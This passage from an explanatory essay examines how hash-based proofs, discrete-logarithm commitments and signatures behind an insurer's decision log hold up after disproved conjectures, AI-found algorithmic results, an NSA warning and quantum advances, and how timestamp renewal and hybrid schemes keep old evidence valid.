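A hash-based proof such as Sable's needs more inspections if a cheater is more likely to pass each one. The proven bound on that chance is close to √ρ, where ρ is the rate of the proof's error-correcting code, meaning the length of the data divided by the length of the encoding. In Sable, ρ is one half, so the bound is about 0.71. Many designers assumed that the true chance was close to ρ itself, which would halve the number of inspections.

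To save work, the verifier checks one random mixture of many encoded lists instead of every list. The assumption, known as the "correlated agreement up to capacity" conjecture, was that if such mixtures often come close to a valid encoding, the original lists must also be close to valid encodings, and must all match them in the same positions. "Close" could mean matching in barely more than a fraction ρ of the positions.

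Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved this in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (2025), along with related conjectures behind several widely used proof systems. They suggested amended conjectures that stop slightly short of the old limit.

The penalty depends on which fallback the designer chooses. For example, the designer of a system with rate one half might choose 74 inspections to get 74 bits of security, meaning a 2⁻⁷⁴ chance of escaping detection.

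| Basis for the bound | Chance of passing one inspection | Security from 74 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Original conjecture, now disproved | 0.5 | 74 bits |
| Amended conjecture, unproven, in a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements | About 0.508 | About 72 bits |
| Proven bound, with Sable's margin | 0.717 | About 36 bits |

The counterexample itself lowers this system's security by about two bits. Relying only on proven bounds halves its security, unless the designer doubles the number of inspections and accepts a larger proof. Solberg had already accepted that tradeoff, which is why Sable makes 153 inspections. In December 2025, the Ethereum Foundation also asked the teams building zkVMs for its network to reach 100 bits of proven security by May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of that year.

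The defence works well here because designers had written the conjecture down, so mathematicians could attack it directly and anyone who relied on it could calculate the loss in an afternoon. Crites and Stewart's result did not by itself produce a forged proof.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially in n. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation that one of its models had found. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that the new algorithm takes subexponential time, which grows more slowly than any exponential but faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open.

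The standard arguments for hash commitments, signatures and the proof systems above assume that efficient cheaters cannot solve certain problems. They do not assume the hypothesis, because "efficient" in textbooks means polynomial-time, and an algorithm can be subexponential without running in polynomial time.

A faster 3-SAT algorithm could in principle help break a hash function, because any question whose answer is quick to check can be rewritten as 3-SAT. Finding a file with a given SHA-256 hash becomes a formula with tens of thousands of variables. Guessing takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, so if the formula has 50,000 variables, a 3-SAT algorithm would have to run in about 2^(n/195) steps, where n is the number of variables, to match guessing. The new algorithms are far slower than that. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates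 that the version Anthropic published independently starts to beat older methods on general 3-SAT at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, down from an earlier figure of 2^(2.2 trillion). Majdoddin also shows that, in a simplified cost model, no algorithm in a broad class that includes this one can gain an advantage below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, which is far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

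*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) makes the general point that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a scheme built on it. This seems right for hashes.

The refutation has more directly affected discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. These curves were attractive because attackers had no good shortcut. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) notes that subexponential methods have long existed for discrete logarithms in finite fields, but that no general counterpart was known for curves. At the end of October, cryptographers in Bochum, including Akshima and Eike Kiltz, used the refutation to build a general subexponential method for curves. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* gives its expected running time on an ordinary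 computer as 2^O(b/(log b)^¼) for a curve over a b-bit field.

The O in the new attack's running time hides an unknown constant. At b = 256, with logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 152 times that constant. The older attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, so the new one is faster only if the constant is below roughly 0.84. Nobody has published a step count for the new attack on P-256, the most common curve of that size. The refutation has therefore weakened the theoretical case for the assumption behind many signatures and commitments, but nobody can yet say by how much for the key sizes people use.

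### Warnings without details

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also reports a calmer joint statement, in which the NSA and two other US bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Two days later, Google and Mozilla said they were abandoning website certificates based on the P-256 curve, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. Slightly more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key. Menezes, the co-author of the 2007 critique, was among the cryptographers who had thought the NSA's warning referred to P-256. Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer, saw no sign that Google and Mozilla believed there was a practical way to break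 it.

An auditor assessing the insurer's P-256 signatures will find it hard to judge the warning, because the reasons for it are secret. Naor's argument for trusting an old assumption depends on a public record of failed attacks, and here the most important attempts may not be public.

Anthropic published related results on 30 November. Its models had found a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, the mathematical basis of the new signature standard ML-DSA. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports an independent estimate that breaking real keys this way would take at least 10^301 operations. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* adds that, at the sizes in use, older attacks need less computation but are also impractical. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'*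 (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

The reviewers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent (quoted at length in Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). Publishing these results would give assumptions the kind of history that Naor wanted. A report that a strong model made no progress against SHA-256 in a month would be real evidence of its security, though weaker than a proof.

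### Discrete logarithms, hashes and quantum computers

Quantum computers widen the gap between the two families. *Post-quantum Hardness Assumptions* (Block, 2026) summarises the two relevant algorithms. Shor's algorithm finds discrete logarithms in polynomial time, so longer keys give little protection. Grover's algorithm only speeds up brute-force search, reducing the work needed to find a collision in an ℓ-bit hash from about 2^(ℓ/2) to about 2^(ℓ/3).

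| | Discrete logarithms | Hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Used in | Pedersen commitments, P-256 signatures, NanoZK | Hash commitments, Merkle logs, Sable, FlashProve |
| Effect of a large quantum computer | Breaks them | Collisions in a 256-bit hash take about 2⁸⁵ steps instead of 2¹²⁸ |
| Remedy | Replace the scheme | Use a 384-bit hash, which restores 2¹²⁸ |

No such computer exists. The largest elliptic-curve key publicly broken on quantum hardware by April 2026 was 15 bits long, according to Project Eleven (2026), a company that offers prizes for such attacks. But the estimated requirements are falling quickly. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that needs 835 error-corrected qubits for a 256-bit curve, down from 1,098. Participants in a public contest cut a combined measure of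 memory and operations for one important step by 86% in about two months, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026).

Hash-based signatures don't rely on discrete logarithms or lattices. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* notes that Anthropic's lattice attack does not affect SLH-DSA, the hash-based standard. The usual complaint about SLH-DSA is size, since its smallest signatures take 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. The extra size matters for a blockchain, but an insurer that signs 400 decisions a day would store only about 3 MB more each day.

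### What happens to old evidence

Suppose a claimant sues in 2046 over a refusal made in 2026, and some of the cryptography has failed in the meantime. The consequences depend on which property failed and which scheme provided it.

A Pedersen commitment can lose its binding after it has been published. In the small example with g = 2, h = 3 and remainders after division by 23, the insurer committed to x = 1 with r = 5 and published 4. Once it learns that 3 = 2⁸, it can open that value to any x by setting r = 5 + 8(1 − x), reduced modulo 11. The same discovery breaks the binding of every commitment made with those public numbers. The hidden data still stay secret forever, because the hiding is perfect.

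Hash commitments stay reliable for longer. Someone who learns to find collisions in 2040 can from then on create two files together that share a hash, commit to that hash, and later reveal either file. That ability alone doesn't let them replace the file behind an honest commitment from 2026, because they would need to find a second file that matches a hash already fixed. For a 256-bit hash, this takes about 2¹²⁸ steps even with Grover's algorithm.

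If a signature scheme is broken, the claimant could forge an approval dated 2026, and the insurer could call its genuine refusal a forgery. Old proofs become unreliable too if their soundness depended on the broken assumption, since anyone could now produce one for a false statement.

When encryption or computational hiding fails, the secrets it protected are permanently exposed. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. An insurer that puts encrypted medical files in a public log is relying on the cipher to stay secure for as long as the details could hurt someone.

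### Renewing a timestamp

Signatures, like the binding of a commitment, can outlive the schemes behind them if someone renews the evidence in time. For the refusal of 2026:

1. In 2026 the insurer signs the entry with a P-256 key, and an outside service timestamps it.
2. In 2029 an archive takes the entry, the signature and the old timestamp together, and gets a new timestamp with a longer hash and a hash-based signature.
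3. In 2034 someone publishes a practical attack on P-256. From then on, a P-256 signature proves nothing by itself.
4. In 2046 the court checks the newer timestamp. It shows that the insurer's signature existed in 2029, when forging one was infeasible, so the court can accept it.

The new timestamp has to cover the old signature, because a new signature on an old refusal would show only what the insurer was willing to sign in 2029. Re-signing is enough for software, and iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA tells organisations to re-sign theirs with new algorithms.

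Under the Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard from 2007, an archive can timestamp the old timestamp if only its signature is getting weak. If the hash function is getting weak, the archive must rehash the original files with a new one, because a timestamp over an old hash cannot distinguish between two files that share it. Twenty years of decisions at 400 a day makes 2.9 million files. A single new timestamp can cover them all under one Merkle root, and each claimant's inclusion proof needs about 22 hashes.

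The weak point in step 4 is the assumption that nobody could forge P-256 signatures in 2029. If a company or an intelligence agency had a secret way to forge them by 2028, the renewal might have preserved a forgery. Archives should therefore renew evidence well before any public break. The secrecy around the NSA's warning is a reason to renew P-256 evidence now.

Attested hardware is harder to renew because its signing keys are built into the chip's design. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. An archive can still timestamp old attestation reports, but the insurer may need new machines for new reports.

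### Writing the expiry into the claim

The reviewers of Anthropic's papers recommend hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. This is simple for signatures. The insurer signs each entry once with each scheme and the verifier requires both signatures, so a forger has to break both schemes.

Publishing two commitments to the same file, made with different hash functions, strengthens binding but weakens hiding. To open the pair to a different file, the insurer would have to break the binding of both commitments, but a competitor could learn the file's contents by breaking the hiding of only one. The insurer should therefore use two commitments for the model's hash, but for medical details only if both schemes hide statistically.

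The insurer's long claim about its log could then end like this:

This guarantee lasts until 31 December 2031 or until a named standards body withdraws the hash function or either signature scheme, whichever comes first. An archive outside the insurer will renew every entry at least six months before the planned date. If an entry lapses, the insurer must produce the claim file and the model so that an auditor can repeat the decision. If the insurer cannot, the court should presume the claimant's account is correct.

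The date follows the US deadline for moving the most important federal systems to new signatures. The standards body is included because announcements of breaks are unreliable, and a guarantee that ended with every such claim would be useless. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes a claimed algorithm for breaking lattice problems, which three researchers showed in August could not work.

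The last sentence of the claim includes a presumption because an insurer with something to hide would benefit if its old signatures became worthless, and without a penalty it could let the renewals lapse. The claimant can also keep a copy of the signed letter and have it timestamped independently, which takes one hash and doesn't require the insurer's help.
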